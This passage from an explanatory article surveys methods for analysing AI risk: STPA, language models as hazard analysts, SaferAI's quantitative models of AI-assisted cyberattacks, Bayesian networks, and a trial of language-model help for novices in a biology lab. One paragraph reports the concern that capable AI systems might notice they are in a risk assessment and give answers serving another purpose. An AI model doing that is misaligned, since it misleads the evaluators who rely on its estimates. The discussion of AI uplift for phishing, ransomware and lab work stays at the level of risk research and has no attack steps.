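The result carries over best to the ordinary software and the people around an AI model. A chatbot's filters, monitoring tools and approval procedures can all fail as the capacity program did, when a warning reaches nobody. The image generator had the same kind of gap, because the product team never saw the filter's results.

STPA carries over less well to the AI model itself. Holthaus says that STPA can narrow a search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, because each scenario points to where the software makes an unsafe decision. A neural network has no such lines for an engineer to read and correct.

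Google also has a record of past outages and a clear definition of failure, which is that a service doesn't have enough capacity. With AI, people disagree about whether a picture demeans a group, and a developer may never hear about a fraud committed with its model. A team that applied STPA to these harms would have no comparable set of incidents to check its work against. Criminals who misuse a model will also look for whatever the analysis left out, which the capacity program did not do.

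### Language models as analysts

Language models could make the analysis easy enough to repeat and compare. But the accuracy that Raeisdanaei and colleagues report for their tool measures agreement with human engineers. Finding a hazard that the engineers missed doesn't raise the tool's score, so a high score can't show that the tool finds anything new.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a more structured tool, in which a language model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of error, and the model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. In tests with models from five companies, the tool produced 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system.

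No combination can be skipped partway through such an analysis, but the slots depend on a diagram that the model drew freely. If the model had left the nurses out of the sepsis diagram, as the human analysts did, the software would have created no slots for them, and the finished table would still have looked complete.

The researchers, at Iowa State University, also asked models to analyse the tool itself. They had already drawn up 29 safety principles for it, 21 about how it should write an analysis and eight about the machinery around it, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. The test was how many of these principles the models' analyses would bring up:

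| Models | Principles for writing the analysis | Principles for the surrounding machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Two stronger models | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| Two weaker models | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The choice of model matters, since the weaker pair of models missed most of the second group. The scores are weaker evidence of whether the analyses were any good, because the software counted a principle as covered if certain words or phrases appeared in the text. A model can mention logging without explaining how a missing log could lead to harm. The principles were also the researchers' own, and the models' instructions contained them.

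In a further test, the researchers removed the principles from the models' instructions, and the analyses mentioned more of the hazards specific to AI tools than before. This is some evidence that the models were not simply repeating their instructions. The researchers also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test with the randomness in the models' answers switched off. A company that ran such a tool only once could therefore get good coverage by chance and assume the analysis was thorough.

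The same work showed that comparing lists by their wording can hide agreement, a problem that also affects comparisons between human analysts. An early version of the tool compared two models' lists by their labels and reported total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. A later version looked for shared words but still found far fewer matches than a comparison by meaning, with a gap of 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. A study that matched hazards by their wording could therefore conclude that one method had found dozens of hazards the other missed, when both had found the same ones.

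### What a fair trial would look like

A fair trial would need several teams for each method, because one analyst's results could be due to the analyst rather than the method. The organisers would assign teams to methods at random and give them all the same documents and the same amount of time. Some teams would use STPA, some FMEA, and some would just discuss what might go wrong.

It would be useful to have another group draw only the control diagram. Holthaus describes a Google analysis in which the engineers noticed missing feedback as soon as they had drawn the diagram, before listing any unsafe control actions. If most discoveries come at that point, a company could get much of the benefit with much less work.

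The trial should also include red teams, which can demonstrate that a failure is possible, whereas a hazard analysis only gives reasons to think it is. But a red team with a week to attack Google's capacity program might have missed a warning that reached no one for several weeks. The organisers would need to report which kinds of hazard each method found, because a single total would not show these differences.

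The hardest part is deciding what counts as a correct answer. Organisers could plant flaws in a test system, including organisational ones such as an alarm that goes to a former employee. They could also take a system that later had an accident and give the teams only the documents from before the accident, as long as no team had heard of it. For a language model, the accident would have to be too recent to appear in its training data. Planted flaws are easier to arrange, but organisers can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

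Independent judges who didn't know which method had produced each entry would then merge duplicates and ask the system's engineers which of the remaining hazards were possible. This would penalise a method that listed many impossible hazards.

The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of what both teams missed, using a calculation that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 real hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists (these figures are invented). The second team found half of the first team's hazards, which suggests that it finds about half of all there are. Its 30 would then be half of a total of 60:

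estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 different hazards, so about ten remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are obvious and others are hard for anyone to see, which makes the estimate too low. The calculation can't be applied to the image-generator study, because the same person led the work on both lists.

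## How are numbers put on a pathway?

Knowing how often each pathway is likely to end in harm, and how much damage it would do, helps in deciding which hazards to deal with first. Few records exist of harm caused with AI, so analysts can't simply count past cases. Instead, they divide a pathway into parts small enough to estimate, put a number on each part, and combine the numbers.

SaferAI published one of the first detailed attempts to put numbers on a pathway in two papers in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a general six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

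### The risk equation

For deliberate misuse, the SaferAI team calculates the expected harm in a year by multiplying four factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups each try a certain attack five times a year (all the figures in this example are invented). One attempt in 25 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $250,000. The groups make 100 attempts, succeed four times on average, and cause $1.0 million of damage. AI might then change the factors like this:

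| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 7 | 40% |
| Probability that every step succeeds | 0.04 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $250,000 | None |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$1.0 million** | **$3.15 million** | **215%** |

None of the three increases looks dramatic alone, but together they roughly triple the harm, because 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 3.15.

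Researchers call the increase that comes from using AI *uplift*. The SaferAI team separates "efficacy uplift", a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. In the example, the chance of success rises by a factor of 1.5 and the number of attempts by a factor of 2.1, from 100 to 210. For a defender, more attempts mean more alarms to investigate even if every attack fails, while a higher success rate means that the existing defences are no longer good enough.

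The probability that every step succeeds is also a product of the steps' probabilities. If an attack has four steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the result is 0.04. If an AI model's help raised only the second step's probability, from 0.4 to 0.6, the result would rise to 0.06. As in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula, each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step. The shortcut is exact only if attackers cannot skip steps.

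Some steps offer alternatives, which the team represents with the AND and OR gates of a fault tree and a third gate, CHOICE. An attacker at a CHOICE gate can try only one route, perhaps because a failed attempt would give the attack away. If two independent routes each work half the time, an attacker has a 75% chance of success at an OR gate, where they can try both, and a 50% chance at a CHOICE gate.

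### From a scenario to an estimate

The six steps of the method are:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the range of a risk.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors, and the attack into its steps.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. This is the *baseline*.
4. Choose measurements of AI models, such as benchmark scores, that could indicate how much a model would help.
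5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different scores.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

The second step involves a compromise over how finely to split the pathway. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, and they show where a defence would do most good. But an expert who is asked whether a skilled group could get into a network can draw on everything they know about break-ins. If the analyst splits that question into specific techniques, the list will leave some out. Two experts may also imagine different ways of carrying out the same technique, so their combined estimates may not match any attack that could actually happen. The team keeps splitting a step until an expert could estimate it, and stops sooner if data exist only for the step as a whole.

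### Nine kinds of cyberattack

For the cyber study, the team defined each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. Murray and colleagues calculate that their example categories allow 560 combinations. They favoured attacks already common, dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic scenarios, such as hobbyists attacking a power station, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a difference.

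Attackers have a level from 1 to 5 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where 1 is an amateur and 5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The last column gives the study's estimate for AI systems available in October 2025, compared with the baseline:

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher (the largest increase) |
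| Data theft | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Overloading an online service | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Because the list favours common attacks, it leaves out any that AI might make possible for the first time. Even if it included them, the equation would work poorly. If nobody attempts an attack today, the baseline number of actors is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero.

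For the baselines, the team used reports from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. One specialist reviewed each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in one review and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is reassuring, although the test involved only one person.

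To connect test results to the equation, the team chose two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of competition-style hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. It then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably do, and to estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that model.

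Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people. For steps that depend on deception, the team had to assume that a model's skill at hacking tasks gave some indication of its other abilities. This matters because the largest increase came in phishing, the scenario the benchmarks are least suited to measure.

### Asking nine experts

*Expert elicitation* is a structured way of getting probability estimates from people who know a subject. The nuclear industry has long used it for events too rare to estimate from past frequency. SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates in repeated rounds. They work alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then revise their estimates alone. Skilled forecasters led the discussion.

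For each estimate, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. For example, an expert might estimate 30 groups, with a range of 20 to 80 and 70% confidence. Experts tend to be overconfident when someone else sets the confidence level, and letting them choose their own is meant to reduce this.

Two rounds of this work take weeks or months, according to Murray and colleagues. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered a single scenario, ransomware against small firms, which had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore had to produce 50 estimates, with 200 numbers in total, in each round.

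The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their estimates of these quantities, unlike their estimates of probabilities, also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't go above 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, the disagreement directly affects the estimate of total harm. If one expert expects 30 groups to use a very capable model and another expects 300, their estimates of total harm differ by a factor of ten even if they agree on everything else.

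This is a serious objection to using an average of the nine as a forecast. The SaferAI team replies that people can see from published numbers exactly where they disagree, whereas two experts who both predict a "significant" increase may never discover that they mean different things. Researchers can then focus on the number of attackers instead of refining a probability that everyone already accepts.

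The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everybody else's has a reason to give a wide range. The team measured whether experts did this with a correlation, where 1 means the widest ranges always went with the most unusual estimates and 0 means no connection. Experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave the same estimates for a factor however capable the AI was. Another gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

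### Language models in place of experts

Nine scenarios would need thousands of estimates, so the team also tried using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary experts with different backgrounds and had it answer as each one. They instructed it to analyse the benchmark task, make a first estimate, and check for overconfidence. For eight of the nine scenarios, all the uplift estimates came from these simulated experts, although one human specialist reviewed all the values for implausible ones.

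For the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were much lower than theirs, sometimes by 70%. These gaps multiply, so the humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as large as the model's.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be real agreement, or it could mean that five descriptions given to one language model don't produce five independent opinions. The second explanation is easy to believe. The quality of the estimates changed little in a second round, which is unusual for a Delphi study.

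Some of the language model's answers were also inconsistent. An AI that can do a harder task can do the easier ones too, so it should be at least as useful to an attacker, but the language model sometimes estimated a lower uplift for it. The language model's uncertainty didn't grow steadily with the AI's capabilities either, whereas the humans became much less certain when they had to imagine systems that didn't yet exist.

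### Combining the estimates

The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each run, it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. The spread of answers across thousands of runs would show how uncertain the total is.

Taking all the values in a simulation run from the same expert keeps related opinions together. If an expert expects both more attackers and a higher success rate, the simulation won't combine that expert's number of attackers with a sceptic's success rate.

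The result is a range for the *average* annual harm, and the harm in any single year can fall outside it. Murray and colleagues want analysts to be able to say, for example, that they are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above some level. This doesn't mean that next year's damage has a 90% chance of exceeding $1 billion. In the invented example above, attackers succeed four times a year on average, but they might succeed once in one year and eight times in another.

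Averages are especially hard to estimate when a few attacks cause most of the damage. An expert thinking about a typical ransom may give too little weight to the rare one large enough to bankrupt a company. Both SaferAI papers recommend modelling extreme losses separately, but the cyber study doesn't do this.

### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without them. The estimates were higher still for an AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks. The study found no general tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

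The team also calculated each factor's contribution to the change. Because the factors are multiplied together, it compared their logarithms, which add up. In the invented example, the number of actors and the success rate each account for 35% of the increase, attempts per actor account for 29%, and damage accounts for none. In the nine models, the largest contributor varied by scenario but was never the number of attempts per actor. The simulated experts gave reasons for this such as the greater risk of getting caught.

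The paired scenarios for small and large victims did not show clearly whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. In the ransomware scenarios, AI drew more attackers to small firms than to large ones. In the infrastructure scenarios, it drew more attackers to large sites, but successful attacks increased more at small ones.

The two decreases are odd, since a criminal who finds an AI tool unhelpful can stop using it. One explanation in the simulated experts' responses is that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also identify a technical cause, which is that the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

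The formula that the team used for quantities shows why:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $100,000 but could range from $10,000 to $1 million, with an average of $235,000. If the language model keeps $100,000 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between $50,000 and $150,000, the average falls to $100,000. The expected harm drops by more than half, even though the most likely ransom is unchanged.

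The models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI and leave out improvements in defence, which probably pushes the estimates up. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because attackers without AI still do damage. If safeguards stopped half the groups from using AI in the invented example, the expected harm would be about $2.1 million, halfway between the two totals.

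The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, but thinks they can help with comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to prepare for first. Such comparisons would be fairly safe if the language model underestimated every scenario by the same proportion. But the problem with narrow ranges has the greatest effect where the baseline included a small chance of a very large loss, so it could change the order of the scenarios as well as the size of the numbers.

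### Measuring cost instead

According to Murray and colleagues, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks. Experts were then asked to find the "bottlenecks", meaning any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and the study measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

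Suppose an attack costs $50,000, including $30,000 for one step (again, invented figures). An AI model that halves the cost of this step saves the attacker $15,000. Another model that does a $2,500 step for free saves only $2,500, though it might look more impressive in a demonstration.

Cost helps to explain why there might be more attackers or why they might become more active. The risk equation includes these changes but doesn't explain them. Murray and colleagues see cost and probability as complementary but prefer probability as the main measure, because measuring cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into a common unit. Probabilities are also easier to combine into an estimate of harm, since a 30% cut in the cost of an attack doesn't show how many more attacks there will be.

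### A Bayesian network with three nodes

SaferAI's models are all Bayesian networks, the type of graph that Gansch and colleagues used to model a car's sensors. Each variable is a *node* with its own table of probabilities.

A small example has three nodes. The first is whether an attacker has a highly capable AI model, and suppose that 20% do. It points to the other two, which are whether the attacker gets into a network and whether they can avoid detection there:

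| | With the AI model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Attacker can avoid detection | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Attackers with the AI model do both in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases, and attackers without it in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The overall chance is

0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10

Across all attackers, 20% get in and 30% can avoid detection. Multiplying those two averages, as in the sepsis fault tree, would give only 6%.

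Analysts can also use the network to reason from an effect back to its likely cause. Suppose a company discovers a break-in. Break-ins using the AI model account for 0.12 of the total break-in probability of 0.20, so the chance that this attacker has the model rises from 20% to 60%. The chance that the intruder can stay hidden also rises, from 30% to 50%, even though the company has no direct evidence of how well the intruder hides.

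Finally, an analyst can change an assumption to see how the estimate changes. If half of all attackers had the AI model instead of a fifth, the chance of a successful, undetected break-in would rise from 10% to 22%.

### Using networks to set limits

Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose using these networks to decide when an AI model's risk has become unacceptable (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). They object that most of the limits AI companies now use depend on words such as "meaningful" and treat a model as safe until it passes a fixed level of capability. A few companies do use numbers. For example, a model reaches one of the limits set by Magic, an AI developer, if it makes breaking into critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert.

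Under the proposal, analysts would break a limit like this down into variables they could measure or estimate, such as how persuasive a model's messages are, how skilled the attackers are, and which defences are in place. Each variable would become a node in a network. The final node would represent the limit itself, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. The network would give each state a probability and recalculate these probabilities when new evidence arrived, such as a test result or a report of an attack.

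Experts would supply the first estimates, and real data would gradually outweigh them. One way to combine the two is to treat expert opinion as a certain number of past cases. Suppose experts think 30% of attempts at some step succeed, and analysts give this estimate the weight of 20 cases, six of them successes. If ten real attempts then produce six successes, the new estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. If the experts had been less sure and analysts had given their estimate the weight of only five cases, the same evidence would have moved it to 50%.

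Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but don't propose a specific limit. They accept that society, not statisticians, should decide what counts as intolerable. In practice, this means deciding both how to define the intolerable state and whether, say, an 8% chance of being in it is enough to stop a release.

Some researchers argue that Bayesian networks suit AI better than Monte Carlo simulation, which typically needs a lot of historical data. However, SaferAI runs a Monte Carlo simulation on a Bayesian network and gets many of the inputs from experts, which suggests that this contrast is too sharp.

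The two approaches differ mainly in the questions they are built to answer. SaferAI, which has nine working models, follows one attack at a time and produces an estimate in dollars per year. Its networks include only the connections needed for that total, so they can't show, for instance, how much success at one step should change an analyst's opinion about another. The Berkeley proposal describes how one might build a model that would connect capabilities, attackers and defences more fully and produce the probability of crossing a limit. Such a model could answer more questions, but it would also need many more estimates.

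Members of both groups worked on *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and colleagues), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts and concludes that the field will need several kinds of model. A company choosing between two defences only needs to know which one reduces harm more, so a rough estimate may be enough. To show that the total risk is below a limit, it needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. Scenario models are poorly suited to this because they cover only part of the risk. For example, adding up SaferAI's nine totals would leave out every kind of attack that isn't among the nine.

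### Steps that rise and fall together

An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent, according to the workshop report. Correcting this quickly becomes expensive, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten parameters form 45. An expert who found it hard to estimate ten probabilities would also have to estimate how strongly each one is related to the other nine.

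SaferAI partly accounts for the dependence between steps by estimating each one on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. All the estimates also depend on how capable the AI is. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how an attack's chance of success affects the number of people who attempt it, although an attack that is more likely to succeed should attract more criminals.

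The effect can be large. In the earlier example with AI, 30 groups had a success rate of 6%. Suppose these are averages of two equally likely futures. In one, only 2% of attempts succeed, so only 20 groups try the attack. In the other, 10% succeed and 40 groups try it. With seven attempts per group and $250,000 per success, the expected harm is $0.7 million in the first future and $7.0 million in the second. The average of the two is $3.85 million, whereas multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives $3.15 million.

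A shared cause, such as the AI model in the three-node network, can often represent these connections with fewer numbers. Ten steps that all depend on one yes-or-no variable need 21 numbers, one for the variable and two for each step. Using ten probabilities and a correlation for each of the 45 pairs of steps would take 55. A shared cause covers only the connections that run through it, and the number of probabilities can grow quickly if analysts add many more causes. A node with ten yes-or-no causes could need 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination of their values.

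Jackson and colleagues see a strong practical argument for keeping models small. Each correlation that experts have to guess adds uncertainty, and at some point the extra guesses make the estimate worse than leaving the connection out would. This is a sensible rule for weak connections, but it is harder to defend for the one between success and the number of attackers, which could change the total by a fifth or more.

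### Attackers and defenders who respond

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, and fault trees have the same limit. But cyberattacks involve many loops. For example, a wave of successful attacks leads companies to improve their defences, so fewer attacks succeed, and the criminals then change their methods.

Analysts can get around this by making a copy of the network for each period, so that attacks in January affect defences in February. With monthly copies, the three-node example would have 36 nodes for a year, and analysts would have to estimate how each month affects the next. They could also simulate individual attackers and defenders who react to one another. Experts at the workshop also discussed keeping the network simple and replacing it often, but doubted that the field has enough people to do so.

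SaferAI leaves defenders' reactions out of its first models on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt AI faster. This may be a fair approximation over a few months, but it becomes less convincing over several years, particularly for the estimates that assume a much more capable AI system, because companies would have time to use the same system for defence.

### AI systems that estimate the risks of AI

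If a language model estimates how dangerous language models are, any blind spot it has about them affects the estimate. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable systems might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and give answers that serve some other purpose. They expect policymakers to be more sceptical of a machine's estimates than of an expert's, even when the machine forecasts equally well.

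The main argument for using language models anyway is that few people understand both AI and cybersecurity, and those who do can't spend a month on every scenario. The SaferAI team also tested the language model's consistency by having it estimate uplift from two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, and the results were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that its answers are stable, but not that they are accurate, because a model with a consistent bias would pass the same test. The accuracy of the human experts' estimates is also uncertain.

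On the one scenario with both kinds of estimate, the language model's estimate of additional harm was much lower than the humans'. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth. The direction of the difference should still worry a regulator most, because a company that wanted to release a new AI model would have an obvious reason to prefer the language model's figures, which are cheaper to get and make the release look safer. The regulator could reduce that temptation by choosing a few scenarios and having human experts estimate them, especially the quantities, where the two kinds of estimate differed most.

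## Can a risk model of AI be shown right or wrong?

Insurers compare a flood model's predictions with flood records and stop using models that do badly. Nobody can do this for the worst harms from AI, because those harms have not happened. If a regulator has one estimate of such a harm from human experts and another, ten times lower, from a language model, it has no records to show which is closer to the truth.

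Nobody can show that a risk model is accurate without comparing it with real outcomes, but people build these models to prevent those outcomes. Jackson and colleagues discuss this problem in their 2026 report on the workshop with 22 experts.

Years without a disaster are some evidence, but weak. If a disaster has the same chance p of happening every year, then

P(n years without a disaster) = (1 − p)ⁿ

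Five years without the predicted harm rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Testing an estimate of 1% a year this way would take about 300 years. AI systems also change so fast that the risk in the first year is a poor guide to the risk in the fifth.

The workshop participants did not solve this problem. They settled for the more modest aim of giving decision-makers enough information to choose sensibly under uncertainty, and discussed several partial tests.

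### Checking against past attacks

Smaller harms leave records, especially in cybercrime. An analyst can backtest a risk model by giving it the inputs for a past year and comparing its estimate with the losses that companies reported.

Records of past attacks are poor. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers reveal little about their work, and what they do reveal is mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can report only the attacks they notice. Suppose investigators know of four successful attacks of some kind. If criminals made 100 attempts, the success rate was 4%, but if they made 400, it was 1%. Backtesting a model against the four successes would not show which rate was right.

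Workshop participants added that sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and that incident databases seldom record which tools the attacker used. Public lists of software flaws usually omit AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it.

Measuring what AI adds will also get harder, because analysts need to know what attackers achieve without it, and there may soon be few attackers who don't use it. Jackson and colleagues expect that experiments with recruited participants may then be the only way to estimate this uplift.

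### Varying the inputs

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst varies the inputs and measures how much the result changes, which shows where better data would help most.

Murray and colleagues did a similar calculation for their nine cyberattack models, measuring how much the spread of possible totals would change if they knew one factor exactly. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single study would settle the total.

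Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the factors rank in the same order of importance when different experts supply the inputs. A model that passes both checks is less likely to be badly wrong because of one inaccurate input. It can still be wrong, since an analyst can vary only the inputs the model includes. Varying the inputs to the cyberattack models would not show how much an AI company's safeguards matter, because the risk equation has no factor for safeguards.

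### Comparing several models

Weather forecasters get better results by averaging several models and giving more weight to those with a good record. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models for AI risk too. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, people can be more confident in those answers. If the answers differ, it is worth studying the assumptions behind the difference.

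AI risk models are harder to check than weather forecasts. Forecasters can check yesterday's prediction this morning, but AI risk models have no track record to help decide how much weight to give each one. Agreement between models is also weak evidence when they share sources, because two teams that rely on the same police reports and the same benchmark may be making the same mistake.

Jackson and colleagues reply that agreement about what to do may matter more than agreement about the size of the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model estimates the harm from some attack at $2 million a year and another at $20 million. In both, safeguard A would prevent 40% of the harm and safeguard B 20%. A company that can have only one should choose A, whichever model is right. But whether A is worth buying at all can still depend on the size of the risk. If A costs $3 million a year, it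 would prevent less harm than it costs under the first model ($0.8 million) and more under the second ($8 million).

### Testing one link with novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test part of a pathway even if they can't test all of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a language model helps beginners do laboratory work, which is a step in many scenarios about biological weapons.

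Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

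The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a common laboratory virus. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around expected success rates, and a companion study collected forecasts from subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record.

| Completed all three core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
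|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Nine successes are too few to show that the language models didn't help. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models making success about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

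Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, more of the language-model group than of the internet group completed the step in 21 cases. After the trial, they combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that language models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

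The language models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner would struggle to notice these errors. Participants who used the models more did no better in the cell-growing task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

### What the trial changes in a risk model

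Suppose an analyst had built a risk model on the forecasts, with a 27% chance that a beginner with a language model completes the core work. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 people should have succeeded. Only four did, which would be very hard to explain by chance. The analyst should lower the figure, and using the observed rate of 5.2% would cut the expected harm from this scenario by about four-fifths.

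The forecasters also expected language models to make success 2.25 times as likely (27 ÷ 12), which is within the trial's confidence interval. So the trial is strong evidence that the work is harder than forecasters thought, but only weak evidence about how much AI helps. If the internet group's 6.6% is correct, the success rate with language models could be anywhere from 1.6% to 17% under that interval. A careful analyst would enter the whole range into the risk model, and the estimate of total harm would then also vary elevenfold.

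The trial did not test the other links, such as how many people would attempt such an attack. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. These choices probably made success more likely than it would be for a beginner working alone. Other conditions made it less likely, since an attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or a skilled partner.

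The result also reflects the AI models of mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools designed for biology make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI.

Such trials cannot test some links. Murray and colleagues note that nobody can realistically test how much AI would help a leading state's best hackers to spy on a weapons manufacturer. Trials also cannot measure the effect of an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Analysts have to rely on expert judgement for both, but the forecasts for the biology trial show how wrong that judgement can be.

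### Why a list of scenarios gives a lower bound

Even a model with every link correct covers only the scenarios its makers chose. The total risk is

total risk = risk from modelled scenarios + risk from everything else

The expected harm from scenarios a model leaves out can't be negative, so the modelled scenarios give a lower bound on the total, which can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $10 million of expected harm a year. If the modelled scenarios add up to $12 million, the AI system is over the limit, whatever the analysts left out. If they add up to $4 million, the regulator can't tell whether the system is within the limit, because the missing scenarios might add $1 million or $50 million.

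Participants at the workshop thought that many current methods give lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues add that no objective test shows whether a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have established lists of attack techniques. There are no past cases of loss of control over an AI system to compare a list with.

The sum is a lower bound only if the estimates in it aren't too high. SaferAI's cyberattack models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt, and either assumption could inflate the total. Overlap between scenarios could also inflate it. One of the nine scenarios covers criminals who steal and sell logins, and its total includes damage from ransomware attacks that use those logins. The two ransomware scenarios don't count that damage again because they begin with a software flaw. Adding a ransomware scenario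 that began with a bought login would count the same losses twice.

A partial list of scenarios is more useful for ranking safeguards. If one safeguard prevents $1.5 million of the modelled harm and another prevents $1 million, the first looks better. That ranking is reasonable as long as the missing scenarios resemble the modelled ones. In a model that consists mostly of phishing attacks, a safeguard against phishing would do well, while one that worked against many rare attacks would appear to prevent little harm.

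### Harm without an attack

Slow, widespread harms are among the largest omissions. Jackson and colleagues exclude job losses and algorithmic bias from their scope, although they think some of the same questions about method may apply. SaferAI's risk equation doesn't fit job losses because it multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts, and replacing workers with software involves no attacker.

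Such harms can still be large. Suppose AI lowered the pay of 10 million workers by $500 a year each, and an attack had a 1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of damage (these figures are invented). The workers would lose $5 billion a year, while the expected cost of the attack would be $1 billion a year. An assessment that covered only attacks would leave out the larger loss.

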